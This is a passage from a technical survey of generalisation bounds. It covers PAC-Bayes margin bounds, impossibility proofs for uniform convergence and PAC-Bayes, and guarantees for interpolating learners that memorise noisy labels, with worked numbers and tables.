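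The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class labels every possible example correctly, which is false in the tests with corrupted labels. This assumption isn't essential, since the general PAC-Bayes theorem gives nearly the same bound on the average error for any distribution. A more serious assumption is that training draws a classifier from the conditioned prior. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which stochastic gradient descent comes close to doing so, but the bound does not account for differences between optimisers.

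The computation adds two more approximations. It replaces the network with its infinitely wide counterpart, which removes any effect of width, and it estimates the orthant probability by expectation propagation, which is fast but introduces errors of unknown size. Running time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so the practical limit is about 100,000 examples.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also explain why bounds are larger for distributions over weights than for distributions over functions. Many weight settings implement the same function, and the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions that generate them. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function, and 600 units have 600! orderings. If the prior treats all orderings alike, a posterior concentrated around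 one of them can have a KL divergence from the prior that is ln(600!) ≈ 3,240 nats larger than that of a posterior spread over all of them, although both make the same predictions. That is nearly half of the 6,900 nats that a useful bound allows with 10,000 examples.

### Exact fits and information criteria

Classification leaves some freedom, because many scores have the right sign. A learner that fits real-valued targets exactly has none, and this changes the meaning of the marginal likelihood. Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, study learners that minimise a regulariser R among all weight settings that fit the data exactly. They start from a Bayesian posterior with noise, let the noise go to zero, and approximate the marginal likelihood. For a kernel machine with a squared-norm regulariser and k(x, x)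 = 1, the resulting criterion is, up to a constant,

ln( YᵀK⁻¹Y/n ) + (1/n) ln det K,

and a smaller value indicates a better model.

Since YᵀK⁻¹Y = 1/γ² for an exact fit of ±1 labels, the first term is ln(1/(γ²n)), which depends on the kernel only through the margin. The determinant in the second term is 1 when the kernel matrix is the identity and smaller for every other kernel with k(x, x) = 1. If two kernels have the same margin, the one whose prior spreads over a smaller volume of possible scores ranks better under the criterion. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* derives similar two-term formulas for other norms and uses them to compare models built from random features.

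Hodgkinson and colleagues present a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected squared loss that contains this criterion. They acknowledge that it is asymptotic rather than a strict upper bound, with the noise going to zero first and then n to infinity. Its value cannot serve as a guarantee, because for the two-class kernel with 10,000 examples the right-hand side is about −1.8, and a squared loss is never negative.

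The exact fit fixes n real numbers, an event with prior probability zero. If the assumed noise has variance v, the KL divergence grows like (n/2) ln(1/v) as v goes to zero. The criterion leaves out this infinite part. This doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same training set, because the missing part is the same for all of them, but the criterion's value no longer indicates how large the true error is. Orthants have positive probability, so bounds based on P_Y don't have this problem.

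The theorem also assumes that the model's output is a smooth function of its weights, which excludes rectifier activations, and that R stays bounded at the chosen weights as n grows. Noisy labels violate the second condition for any fixed kernel, because the squared norm of an exact fit to them must grow at least linearly in n.

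## Do the impossibility proofs cover PAC-Bayes margin bounds?

Since 2019, theorists have proved that whole classes of bounds must fail for some learners or data distributions, even when every label is correct. These proofs identify cases in which a valid bound has to be large, but they cannot invalidate a small bound computed for a particular data set. Whether those cases matter for margin bounds depends on the construction used in each proof.

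### A twin of the training set

A uniform convergence guarantee becomes tighter as the set of classifiers it covers shrinks. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) considered the smallest useful set, which contains only the classifiers that one learner outputs on typical training sets from one distribution. They then built a learner for which even this set is too large to give a useful guarantee.

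Each input has a short part that carries a signal and a long part made of D noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 32/D, so the noise part has squared length of about 32. The learner starts from zero and adds y_i x_i for every training example, which gives w = Σ y_i x_i. Multiplying each score by its label gives three typical values:

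- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is negligible if D is a large enough multiple of n.
- On a training input, the score is about 4 + 32 = 36, because w contains that input's own noise.
- On a training input whose noise part has been negated, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28.

The learner therefore has zero training error and a tiny test error, yet it misclassifies every example in the twin sample, formed by negating the noise in each training input. Since the noise is symmetric, the twin sample has the same distribution as the real one. A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the gap between sample error and true error for all these classifiers on all typical samples, so it must also hold for w on its twin sample, where the gap is almost 1. The bound need not hold on a fraction δ of samples, but nearly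 every remaining sample has a twin that also remains. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that for large enough D the true error is at most ε while the best possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

The labels in this example are clean, but the margins are very small. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length √32, so a score of 36 corresponds to a normalised margin γ of about 1.06/√n. No linear classifier can achieve a noticeably larger margin on these data. The main term of Langford and Shawe-Taylor's bound, 9/(γ²n), is then about 8, or 800%.

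### Why PAC-Bayes does not escape by being one-sided

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that Nagarajan and Kolter's proof relies on a good classifier doing badly on some sample. Guaranteeing low error only requires ruling out the opposite case, in which a bad classifier does well on the training data. The proof would not rule out a one-sided bound of that type, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided, but an appendix to Nagarajan and Kolter's paper shows that the usual ways of derandomising them reintroduce the problem.

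The binary KL form of the theorem shows why. Suppose a margin argument ties each w to a posterior Q of noisy copies whose margins rarely differ from those of w by more than γ/2, as in the spectral-norm bound for deep networks. Since w errs on the whole twin sample, nearly all the copies have margins below γ/2 there, and their margin loss on that sample is 1. On fresh data, their margin loss is at most that of w at level γ, which is at most ε. The PAC-Bayes theorem also holds on the twin sample, so

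[ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ≥ kl(1‖ε) = ln(1/ε).

With zero margin loss on the training set, the bound on the true error is at least 1 − ε. If the true margin loss is 1%, the bound is at least 99%. This holds for every prior, including one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. Using only the upper half of the theorem does not help, because the KL divergence is equally large either way. Nagarajan and Kolter use a simplified form of the theorem and get a lower limit of about 1 − 3.5ε on the bound.

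Langford and Shawe-Taylor's original argument chooses Q so that w is its majority vote, then bounds w's error by twice the Gibbs error. The twin sample limits this method too. At least half of Q errs on each twin example, so the Gibbs classifier's error on the twin sample is at least ½. If the Gibbs classifier's true error is b, the complexity term is at least kl(½‖b), and the Gibbs bound is at least the larger of b and 1 − 2√(b(1−b)). This lower limit is smallest at b = 1/5, where it is 20%, or 40% after doubling. A guarantee of 40% is slightly better than guessing, but w's true error is close to zero.

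Bounding the prior probability of all consistent classifiers also fails in this example if the prior favours no direction. For large D, ln(1/P(V)) is about 0.66n, which gives a Gibbs bound of 48%. That bound is nearly tight, because a random consistent classifier errs on about 46% of fresh inputs. The majority vote is still accurate, because the many weak votes for the right label add up. Doubling the Gibbs bound to cover the majority vote gives 96%, so almost all of the looseness comes from this last step.

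Setting the noise weights to zero gives an accurate classifier with few parameters and a small bound. Nagarajan and Kolter's result means that no bound of the types they cover can extend that guarantee to w.

### Norm bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter wanted to explain their measurements on real networks. They trained fully connected networks of depth five, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a raw margin of at least 10. With one image per gradient step, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the size of the training set. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The spectral-norm bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much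 data, the test error falls to less than a third of its original value and the bounds become more than six times as large.

Label noise makes the norms of kernel machines grow, but MNIST has almost none. Batch size matters more here. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell only like n^(−0.23) as the training set grew, while the test error fell like n^(−0.44). At a fixed 16,384 examples, switching from large to small batches raised the bounds by a factor of about 100 and slightly lowered the test error. Raising the margin threshold γ to the median training margin did not fix the problem, because the margin loss was already 50% and the remaining term still grew like n^0.48.

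These measurements concern particular bounds, and a better norm might behave differently. Nagarajan and Kolter give evidence against uniform convergence itself. They trained a wide two-layer network to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and its test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which produces a sample with the original distribution. The network misclassified all of this new sample, even with about 65,000 points. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network made no errors on either sample, so the failure depends on how close the classes are.

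### Counting only the classifiers that interpolate

The twin argument needs a classifier that errs on the sample under consideration. A guarantee that covers only classifiers with zero error on that sample avoids the argument, because w does not interpolate its twin sample. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, applied the same restriction to noisy linear regression. They first extended the negative results, proving that uniform convergence over all predictors of bounded norm cannot show any learning in their setting. They also proved that no two-sided bound can show that the error of the minimum-norm interpolant approaches the noise level. A tight bound holds for interpolants of low norm.

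A simplified case shows how the norm can carry the information. Let the inputs have a few signal coordinates and a very large number of noise coordinates, with the noise part of each input having squared length λ. An interpolant's signal weights leave a residual at each training point, and its noise weights must supply exactly that residual. Because the noise parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, supplying the residuals takes a squared norm of at least their sum of squares divided by λ. The noise weights contribute almost nothing on a fresh input, so the squared error there is about the average squared residual. For every interpolant at once, therefore,

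squared error ≤ λ‖w‖²/n, approximately.

If fitting the signal takes little of the norm, the smallest possible value of the right-hand side is the noise level. An interpolant with α times the minimum norm has an error of at most about α² times the noise level. The squared norm grows in proportion to n, as the objection from noisy labels requires, but the bound still works because its constant is exactly 1. Zhou and colleagues present their result as an answer to Belkin's claim that no uniform bound has constants tight enough for interpolating learners. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler et al., 2021) extends the approach to general sets of interpolants under Gaussian data, replacing the norm with the Gaussian width of the set, which measures how far the set reaches in a random direction on average.

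These results concern squared error, which is not always informative about classification. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the exact fit of the ±1 labels has squared norm n/36, and λ = 32, so the formula gives 0.89. The true squared error is about 0.79, because scores on fresh inputs are about 1/9 rather than 1. The bound is nearly tight for squared error but gives no useful guarantee for the classifier, whose signs are almost always right.

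### Bounding a surrogate instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided uniform convergence but apply it to a different predictor. For a learned classifier h and any surrogate Q, possibly random, the expected gap between true and training error splits into three parts:

E[e(h) − ê(h)] = E[e(h) − e(Q)] + E[e(Q) − ê(Q)] + E[ê(Q) − ê(h)].

Uniform convergence bounds the middle part, and other arguments bound the rest. The surrogate may make training errors that h does not, which is useful when h has fitted noise. For linear regression with more dimensions than examples, Negrea and colleagues choose as the surrogate the minimum-norm interpolant of the same inputs with the label noise removed. Its training error on the noisy labels approaches the noise level, and uniform convergence holds for the set of all such surrogates. The argument recovers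 an earlier result by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler that the original interpolant's error approaches the noise level when the input covariance has suitable eigenvalues. The first version of the argument assumed slightly less, but Alexander Tsigler found an error in it.

Their second example is a classifier on strings of 2d bits that is correct everywhere except on the bitwise opposites of its training inputs. It has a twin sample too, and two-sided uniform convergence fails completely. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random ones, redrawn for each prediction, and keeps the rest. A Gibbs classifier of this kind has the same expected true error as h, so derandomisation costs no factor of two. The resulting bound is at most

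(n−1)/2^(2d) + 2√(ln 2) · √( n((2d−k)n + 1) ) / 2^k.

For 100-bit inputs and 10,000 examples, forgetting 20 bits of each input gives a bound of about 14%, and forgetting 30 bits gives 0.013%.

A practitioner cannot normally compute such a bound, because building the surrogate requires the noise-free labels in the regression example and the input distribution in the bit-string example. The bounds also limit the expected error over training sets, while a PAC-Bayes margin bound applies to the training set at hand with probability 1 − δ.

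### When the predictor does not reveal the distribution

Bartlett and Long asked whether any bound computed from the learned predictor could certify the success of interpolating noisy data. They consider the minimum-norm linear interpolant and measure its excess squared error over the best possible predictor. Their theorem covers every bound, however it is derived, that depends only on the predictor, n and δ, is valid for all suitably scaled distributions, and does not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two.

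The proof compares two distributions that lead to the same predictors. In the harmless one, the inputs are Gaussian in about n² dimensions, with one strong direction and many weak ones, and the interpolant's excess error is at most of order 1/√n. The harmful one consists of 2n inputs drawn in advance from a similar Gaussian, with a fresh noisy label each time one is sampled. About 1.39n samples from it contain about n distinct inputs, and the interpolant fits the average label at each. With the label noise in the harmless case adjusted to match this averaging, the interpolants from the two distributions are statistically identical.

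Under the harmful distribution, about 35% of the possible inputs appear exactly once in training. On such an input the interpolant repeats one noisy label, so its expected squared error against a fresh label is twice the noise variance. Its overall excess error is therefore at least about a third of the noise variance. For most sample sizes, a bound valid for both distributions must be at least a constant for the harmless one as well.

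A PAC-Bayes margin bound has the form that this theorem excludes. The margin of an exact fit is 1/‖f‖, so the bound depends only on the predictor, n and δ, and it falls as n grows. However, the theorem does not formally cover margin bounds, because it concerns regression with squared error. It also rules out only bounds that converge to the Bayes risk, so a bound that stays within a sufficiently large constant of the Bayes risk remains possible. A bound that uses the whole training set could also avoid the theorem's restriction, because repeated inputs would distinguish the two distributions, but standard margin bounds have no term for repeats.

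### Thresholds, and what a margin changes

In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran prove an impossibility result for PAC-Bayes itself, using the simplest linear classifiers. These are thresholds on the number line, which label x as +1 if x > k and as −1 otherwise. Any learner that returns a threshold consistent with its training data reaches an error below 25%, with 99% confidence, from fewer than 50 examples. Yet for every learner, sample size and chosen number, there is a distribution with clean labels on which, with probability at least 1/16, the learner either errs more than 25% of the time or has a KL divergence between its posterior and the prior above that number. This holds for every prior, even one that depends on the distribution.

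1. By Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure, a large enough ordered set of inputs contains a big subset on which the learner's predictions depend almost only on the order of the inputs, and hardly on their values.
2. Take the uniform distribution on this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. An accurate learner's probability of predicting +1 must climb from near 0 to near 1 along the subset, so it must jump by an amount of order 1/n at some training input.
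3. Move that training input to a neighbouring position, and the jump moves with it. Every position gives a different posterior, and no single prior can be close to all of them. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper records an objection that the chosen PAC-Bayes bound was far from the tightest, and a reply that even Seeger's version can fail. A tighter bound cannot help when the KL divergence is unbounded.

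The theorem requires an enormous input domain. Its lower bound involves the logarithm of the domain size iterated n times, so it is vacuous for inputs stored as 64-bit numbers, even with two examples. A uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds on these inputs gives a divergence of at most 44 nats, and with 1,000 examples, the error of any consistent threshold is bounded at about 5%.

Suppose the possible inputs are 10, 100, 1,000, ..., 10^N, all equally likely, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive training input. No other possible input lies between this threshold and the smallest positive training input, so the classifier changes whenever that training input does. Even with the best prior, the KL divergence averages about ln(N/n) + 1 nats, which grows without limit as N increases. When the inputs are rescaled so that the largest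 is 1, the margin around the true threshold is only about 10^(−N/2).

Suppose instead that all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that none is within γ of the true threshold. A grid with spacing 2γ has about 1/γ thresholds, and at least one of them separates the classes. With a uniform prior on the grid, a learner that returns a consistent grid point has a divergence of about ln(1/γ), however many inputs are possible. For γ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the bound is 1.2%. The Gaussian posterior of Langford and Shawe-Taylor also has a divergence that doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. It is about 4.5/γ² in any number of dimensions.

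*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* generalizes the result. If a class has a learner whose KL divergence from a distribution-dependent prior stays bounded, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. The dimension is infinite for thresholds, and so also for linear classifiers in general. But if inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is γ, the perceptron, a classical online algorithm, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, so the margin removes this obstacle to a bounded KL divergence.

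The impossibility also disappears if the input distribution is known before the learner is chosen. Livni and Moran note that a finite set of about 1/ε thresholds then approximates every other threshold to within ε, and a learner restricted to that set has a small divergence from a uniform prior over it. No single distribution is hard for all learners, so their proof has to construct a hard distribution for each learner.

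### Bounds that cannot be tight everywhere

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 complexity measures, some from theoretical bounds and others from empirical work. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, interpreted these experiments as showing that none of the bounds was tight across all networks, and proved that this was unavoidable for bounds that depend only on the training set and the learned classifier. They name margin bounds as an example.

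Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, the distribution over those inputs is uniform, and there are at most d/2 training examples. Suppose also that two learners return the same classifier h on the same sample. The first always returns h when it fits the data, and the true labels come from h, so its true error is zero. The second picks at random among all consistent classifiers, so it guesses on unseen inputs, and its expected error is at least 25%. A bound computed from h and the sample has the same value for both, so any such estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for roughly half of the combinations of learner and distribution in at least one of these two settings.

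The impossibility theorem covers margin bounds, but only where they are already vacuous. Suppose linear classifiers can label d inputs of length 1 in every way with margin γ. For some choice of labels, the sum Σ y_i x_i has length at most √d, while a margin of γ on every input requires a length of at least dγ, so d is at most 1/γ². With n ≤ d/2 examples, γ²n is at most ½, and the margin bound's main term is at least 1,800%. Once n is well above 1/γ², the impossibility argument no longer applies to classifiers with that margin.

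Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that depend on the learning algorithm, and they find a trade-off in which no estimate of a learner's error can be accurate on all distributions if the learner does well on some suitable family of them. Their example is a class of linear functions over a finite field with d inputs, of which parities are the simplest case. With 11 labels and fewer than d examples, any estimate for a learner that favours a suitable subset of these functions is off by about 0.45 with probability at least 0.4. For parities, it is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14. PAC-Bayes bounds are consistent with this limit. A uniform prior over the 2^d parities gives a divergence of d ln 2, and the bound is vacuous with fewer than d examples. With 10d examples, it is about 7%.

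A certificate doesn't have to be tight everywhere. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge the argument that uniform tightness is unimportant because a practitioner can check how tight a bound is for a particular trained model. They advise stating for which distributions or learners a bound should be tight.

### Guarantees that depend on the unknown distribution

The proofs of Bartlett and Long and of Gastpar and colleagues rely on the bound having the same value under two different distributions. A bound that contains properties of the true distribution can differ between them. For example, the condition for the minimum-norm interpolant to succeed in regression concerns the eigenvalues of the inputs' true covariance. Bartlett and Long observe that the eigenvalues estimated from the sample are very poor approximations of the true ones in exactly the cases where interpolation does no harm. The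 theory explains why the interpolant succeeds, but nobody can confirm the condition from the sample alone.

Masegosa and Ortega's *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2025) takes the same approach for general models. For each model, large-deviation theory gives a function that describes how unlikely the average training loss is to fall far below the true loss. The bound can be tight for interpolating learners even when the model class is very large. But the function depends on how the model's loss varies under the true distribution, so one cannot evaluate the bound from the sample alone.

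Lintilhac and Shaikh's PAC-Bayes bound for transformers is an oracle bound, meaning it depends on the unknown target function, here through the number and size of its terms. Such a bound can still yield predictions about learning. When the task is to compute the parity of many bits, the bound is much lower for a transformer that writes out intermediate steps than for one that must give the answer at once, because the first only has to learn a function of two bits at each step.

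Letting the prior depend on the distribution is not enough to avoid every impossibility proof. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument and Livni and Moran's theorem both allow such a prior, and the KL divergence is still too large. The table lists what each theorem excludes.

| Theorem | What it excludes | Is a PAC-Bayes margin bound included? | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Two-sided uniform convergence, and PAC-Bayes bounds whose posterior stays close to w, for particular learners and distributions | Yes, but the linear example has margins of only about 1/√n | Bounds that cover only interpolants; bounds on a surrogate |
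| Bartlett and Long | Bounds on excess squared error that depend only on the predictor, n and δ | In form, but the theorem concerns regression | Bounds that use the true distribution, or possibly the whole sample |
| Livni and Moran | Any bound based on the KL divergence from a prior, for thresholds on a huge domain | Only when margins are negligible | Bounds that assume a margin; limited numerical precision; learners designed for a known input distribution |
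| Gastpar and colleagues, for any learner | Bounds from the sample and classifier that are tight for all learners and distributions, when n ≤ d/2 | Yes, but only where γ²n is at most about ½ | Valid bounds that are loose in some cases; bounds for stated distributions or learners |
| Gastpar and colleagues, for a known learner | Bounds that are tight on all distributions for a learner that does well on some | Yes, for the classes studied and fewer than d examples | Bounds that state the distributions on which they are tight |

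## What can be promised to a learner that has fitted noise

The impossibility proofs do not rule out a bound that stays a fixed distance above the Bayes risk. With noisy labels, such a bound is still useful if it is below the error of guessing. An interpolating learner has memorised every wrong label in its training set, so the distance depends on how much memorising those labels adds to the KL divergence.

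### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learners that fit noise by the limit of their expected error as the training set grows and the data distribution stays fixed. With K classes, overfitting is benign if the limit equals the Bayes risk R*. It is tempered if the limit lies between R* and 1 − 1/K, the error of a uniformly random guess, and catastrophic if the limit reaches 1 − 1/K. The weighted neighbour rule of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra is benign. The one-nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, with a limit of 2η(1−η) when noise flips each label with probability η.

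Trained networks showed tempered overfitting in experiments by Mallinar and colleagues. They flipped a share of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and trained a large convolutional network until it fitted every label. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not bring it down to the optimum. On MNIST, one network's overfitting was close to benign after a single pass through the data and tempered once the network had fitted every label.

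In kernel regression, the eigenvalues of the kernel determine the type of overfitting as the sample size n grows without bound in a fixed dimension d. If the eigenvalues fall as a power law with exponent α, the exact fit is tempered, and its excess squared error tends to α − 1 times the noise variance. For the Laplacian kernel, this excess shrinks like 1/d. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic in this limit. This is compatible with its good performance on noisy MNIST, because the limit concerns squared error and unbounded n.

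### The cost of memorising flipped labels

Suppose that noise flips the labels of a good classifier h* independently with probability η. To fit a training set of n examples, a learner must reproduce about ηn flips. The number of ways to place them is about 2^(nH(η)), where H is the binary entropy in bits:

H(η) = η log₂(1/η) + (1−η) log₂(1/(1−η)).

Consider a prior that picks h* with probability P(h*) and then reverses its output at each possible input independently with probability η. The possible inputs are so numerous that none repeats. If exactly ηn training labels are wrong, the resulting classifier matches all n labels with probability

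η^(ηn) (1−η)^((1−η)n) = 2^(−nH(η)).

The version space V therefore has prior probability at least P(h*) · 2^(−nH(η)). Substituting this into the bound for the prior conditioned on V gives

e(Q) ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(η)) · ( δ P(h*) / (2√n) )^(1/n),

and the last factor tends to 1 as n grows. The limit is 1 − 2^(−H(η)). The analyst need not know η, because a prior that first draws the flip rate uniformly between 0 and 1 adds only about ln(n+1) nats to the divergence.

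At 10% noise, H(η) is 0.469 bits and the limit is 27.8%. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and P(h*) = 2^(−100), the label flips contribute 3,251 nats to the complexity term and h* contributes 69. The resulting bound is 28.3%.

| Flip rate η | H(η) in bits | Limit of the bound, 1 − 2^(−H(η)) | True error of a random draw, 2η(1−η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.286 | 18.0% | 9.5% |
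| 10% | 0.469 | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 0.722 | 39.4% | 32.0% |
| 40% | 0.971 | 49.0% | 48.0% |

The last column holds when the classifiers built from h* dominate V. Each of them flips the label given by h* on a fraction η of fresh inputs, so it errs when either it or the noise flips that label, but not both.

The bound is below 50% at every noise level below 50%. Belkin doubted that a general bound could have constants tight enough for very noisy data, but this one does for a classifier drawn at random from V. This result requires the exact binary KL form of the theorem, because Pinsker's inequality would give 40% at 10% noise and 50% at 20%.

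At a fresh input, most classifiers in V agree with h*, so the majority vote is h* and reaches the Bayes risk. But the usual lemma bounds the vote's risk only by twice the Gibbs bound, which gives a limit of 56% at 10% noise. This limit is better than guessing only when the flip rate is below about 8.4%.

No other prior lowers the average KL divergence of a learner that memorises its labels. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating learner stores exactly n·H(Y|X) bits about its training labels beyond what the inputs reveal, where H(Y|X) is the entropy of the label given the input. This is because anyone with the trained model and the training inputs can read off every label, including the wrong ones. The average KL divergence from any fixed prior is therefore at least n·H(Y|X) bits. With random label flips this is nH(η) bits, so a zero-error bound computed from the average divergence cannot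 fall below 1 − 2^(−H(η)).

### The same data under a margin bound

In the earlier example of a kernel with two classes of 5,000 examples, the independent part of each score lets a function take the wrong sign at one training input without changing its other values, which makes memorising easy.

Flipping 500 labels in each class raises ln(1/P(V)) from 618 to about 3,410 nats, of which the flips account for 3,251. The Gibbs bound is then 29%, and the true error of a random consistent function is about 19%.

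The squared norm of the exact fit, YᵀK⁻¹Y, rises from 196 to about 3,760, so the largest possible margin drops from 0.071 to 0.016. Even with the best threshold, Langford and Shawe-Taylor's construction bounds the error of the Gibbs classifier at about 45% and that of the exact fit at 89%. Doubling the better Gibbs bound, about 29%, gives 58% for the exact fit. Both bounds on the exact fit exceed 50%, so neither guarantees that it beats random guessing. The overfitting is nevertheless benign, since the exact fit errs only 10% of the time, because its score on a fresh input follows the majority label of the input's class.

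### The shortest consistent description

A deterministic learner can also get this guarantee. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023), the learner outputs the shortest program that fits every training label. A program h of length |h| bits has prior probability 2^(−|h|), so a posterior concentrated on h has a divergence of |h| bits from the prior.

If 1,000 of 10,000 training labels are flipped, the obvious way to fit them, a good program plus a list of exceptions, gives a vacuous bound. Telling the training inputs apart takes about 27 bits per exception, so the list is about 27,000 bits long, more than the 10,000 bits needed to record every label.

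The list wastes space by identifying inputs when only their labels matter. Manoj and Srebro instead use a hash function, which assigns each input a pseudo-random bit.

1. Let each bit equal 1 with probability η. One such random function matches all the flips in the sample with probability about 2^(−nH(η)).
2. A family of slightly more than 2^(nH(η)) random functions therefore probably contains one that matches. A counting argument shows that a single family exists that works for every possible sample of that size and flip count.
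3. The program says "take the first such family in alphabetical order" and then gives the index of the right function. The first part has a fixed length and the index takes about nH(η) bits.

The total is nH(η) bits plus a few logarithmic terms, or about 4,700 bits in the example. The program would take impractically long to run, but the bound depends only on its length.

For any distribution in which the same input never carries two different labels, the expected error of the shortest consistent program is at most

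1 − 2^(−H(L(h))) + constant · ( |h| + log₂(n b) ) / n

for every program h. Here L(h) is the true error of h and b is roughly the number of input bits that one must read to distinguish the training examples. The guarantee holds at every sample size and needs no assumption about the noise. The program h can be any competitor, and a longer one may give the best bound when n is larger.

When the noise is independent of the input, Manoj and Srebro find that the error of the shortest program that fits the sample has an exact limit of 2η(1−η), or 18% at 10% noise. The program needs almost all of its nH(η) bits to encode the flipped labels, so it can't also record which inputs were in the sample. It therefore reverses h* as often on fresh inputs as on training inputs. The program that lists the exceptions would reach the Bayes risk, since fresh inputs almost never match the list, but it is longer,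 so a learner that prefers the shortest description chooses the worse predictor.

The limit can also be lower. If the labels are coin flips on a fifth of the inputs and deterministic elsewhere, both the Bayes risk and the limit are 10%. Manoj and Srebro do not know of any distribution for which the shortest program's limiting risk exceeds 2R*(1−R*), so its guarantee of 1 − 2^(−H) may be loose. They suspect that such a distribution would need a best classifier that has a short description and label probabilities that lack one.

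### Small networks and random networks

No one can compute the shortest program. Harel, Hoza and colleagues prove the same limits for neural networks in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024). Their networks take d-bit inputs. The weights and the units' outputs are 0 or 1, and each unit has a multiplier of −1, 0 or 1. A fixed "teacher" network of this kind produces the clean labels, and noise flips a share η of them.

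The main step of the proof is to construct a network of depth 14 that memorises any pattern of label flips with about nH(η) weights. Two more layers combine this network with the teacher. For any fixed depth of at least 16, the smallest network that fits the data exactly therefore has an expected error of at most 1 − 2^(−H(η)) in the limit, however the noise depends on the input. If the noise is independent of the input, the error tends to 2η(1−η).

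Both limits also hold for a second learner, which draws all its weights uniformly at random from those that fit the training set. Its network may have many more weights than there are examples. A multiplier of 0 switches off an unneeded unit and leaves its incoming weights free to take any value, so the amount that the surplus adds to the bound grows with the number of units, not the number of weights. For arbitrary noise, the error exceeds the limit by at most the order of (number of units) · log(width)/n. For independent noise, the error differs from 2η(1−η) by at most the order of the square root of that quantity.

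The theorem has several conditions:

- Each layer must be wider than the teacher's by at least about n^(3/4) units.
- The sample must be much larger than d² log d.
- The sample must also be small enough that inputs rarely repeat. For uniformly distributed inputs this means far fewer than 2^(d/2) examples.

For 100-bit inputs, the last two conditions require n to be well above 66,000 and well below 10^15. The width condition matters more in practice. With 16 layers of the minimum width, and with constants and most logarithms ignored, the excess term for arbitrary noise falls below 10 percentage points only at around 10^15 examples, and the square-root term for independent noise takes even more examples to fall that far. Harel and colleagues concede that the required depth and width may be impractical for real data sets.

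The bound also depends on the precision of the weights. If each weight can take one of q values, the same construction uses log₂ q bits per weight, and the limit for arbitrary noise becomes 1 − q^(−H(η)). The bound stays below 50% only for noise below 11% with four values, and below about 1.7% with 256 values. A prior over fine-grained weights does not by itself make memorising take more bits, but no one has found a construction that uses the extra precision efficiently.

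Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the random-weight argument to rectifier networks of width W with real-valued weights. Here a single weight setting has probability zero, so they show that a small network that fits the data remains nearly unchanged under small changes to its weights, and they measure the volume of large networks that imitate it. An adversary may corrupt m of the n training outputs, by a bounded amount each. Up to logarithms, the probability that the fitted network is noticeably wrong about the clean function is at most of order

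W (wD + m) d / n,

where D is the depth of the large network and w and d are the width and depth of a small network that computes the clean function. If a share η of the outputs is corrupt, the bound cannot fall below roughly Wη, so 1% of corrupt outputs already makes it vacuous at width 100. In their proof, each memorised output restricts about W weights, far more than the 4.7 bits per flip that the entropy calculation allows at 10% noise. The result also holds only at suitable sample sizes, because a logarithmic factor eventually makes the bound grow again.

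A guarantee for randomly drawn classifiers may not describe the classifier that training produces. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, show that all but an exponentially small share of consistent linear classifiers predict about equally well. In the overparameterised regime of their model, gradient descent finds classifiers that outperform the vast majority of these, so an accurate bound on the typical classifier would underestimate how well the trained one predicts.

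### Priors that make memorising expensive

Every result so far relies on a prior that provides cheap ways to flip labels. Without one, fitting the noise can be disastrous. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the learner that chooses the posterior Q to minimise

n H(ê(Q)) + λ KL(Q‖P),

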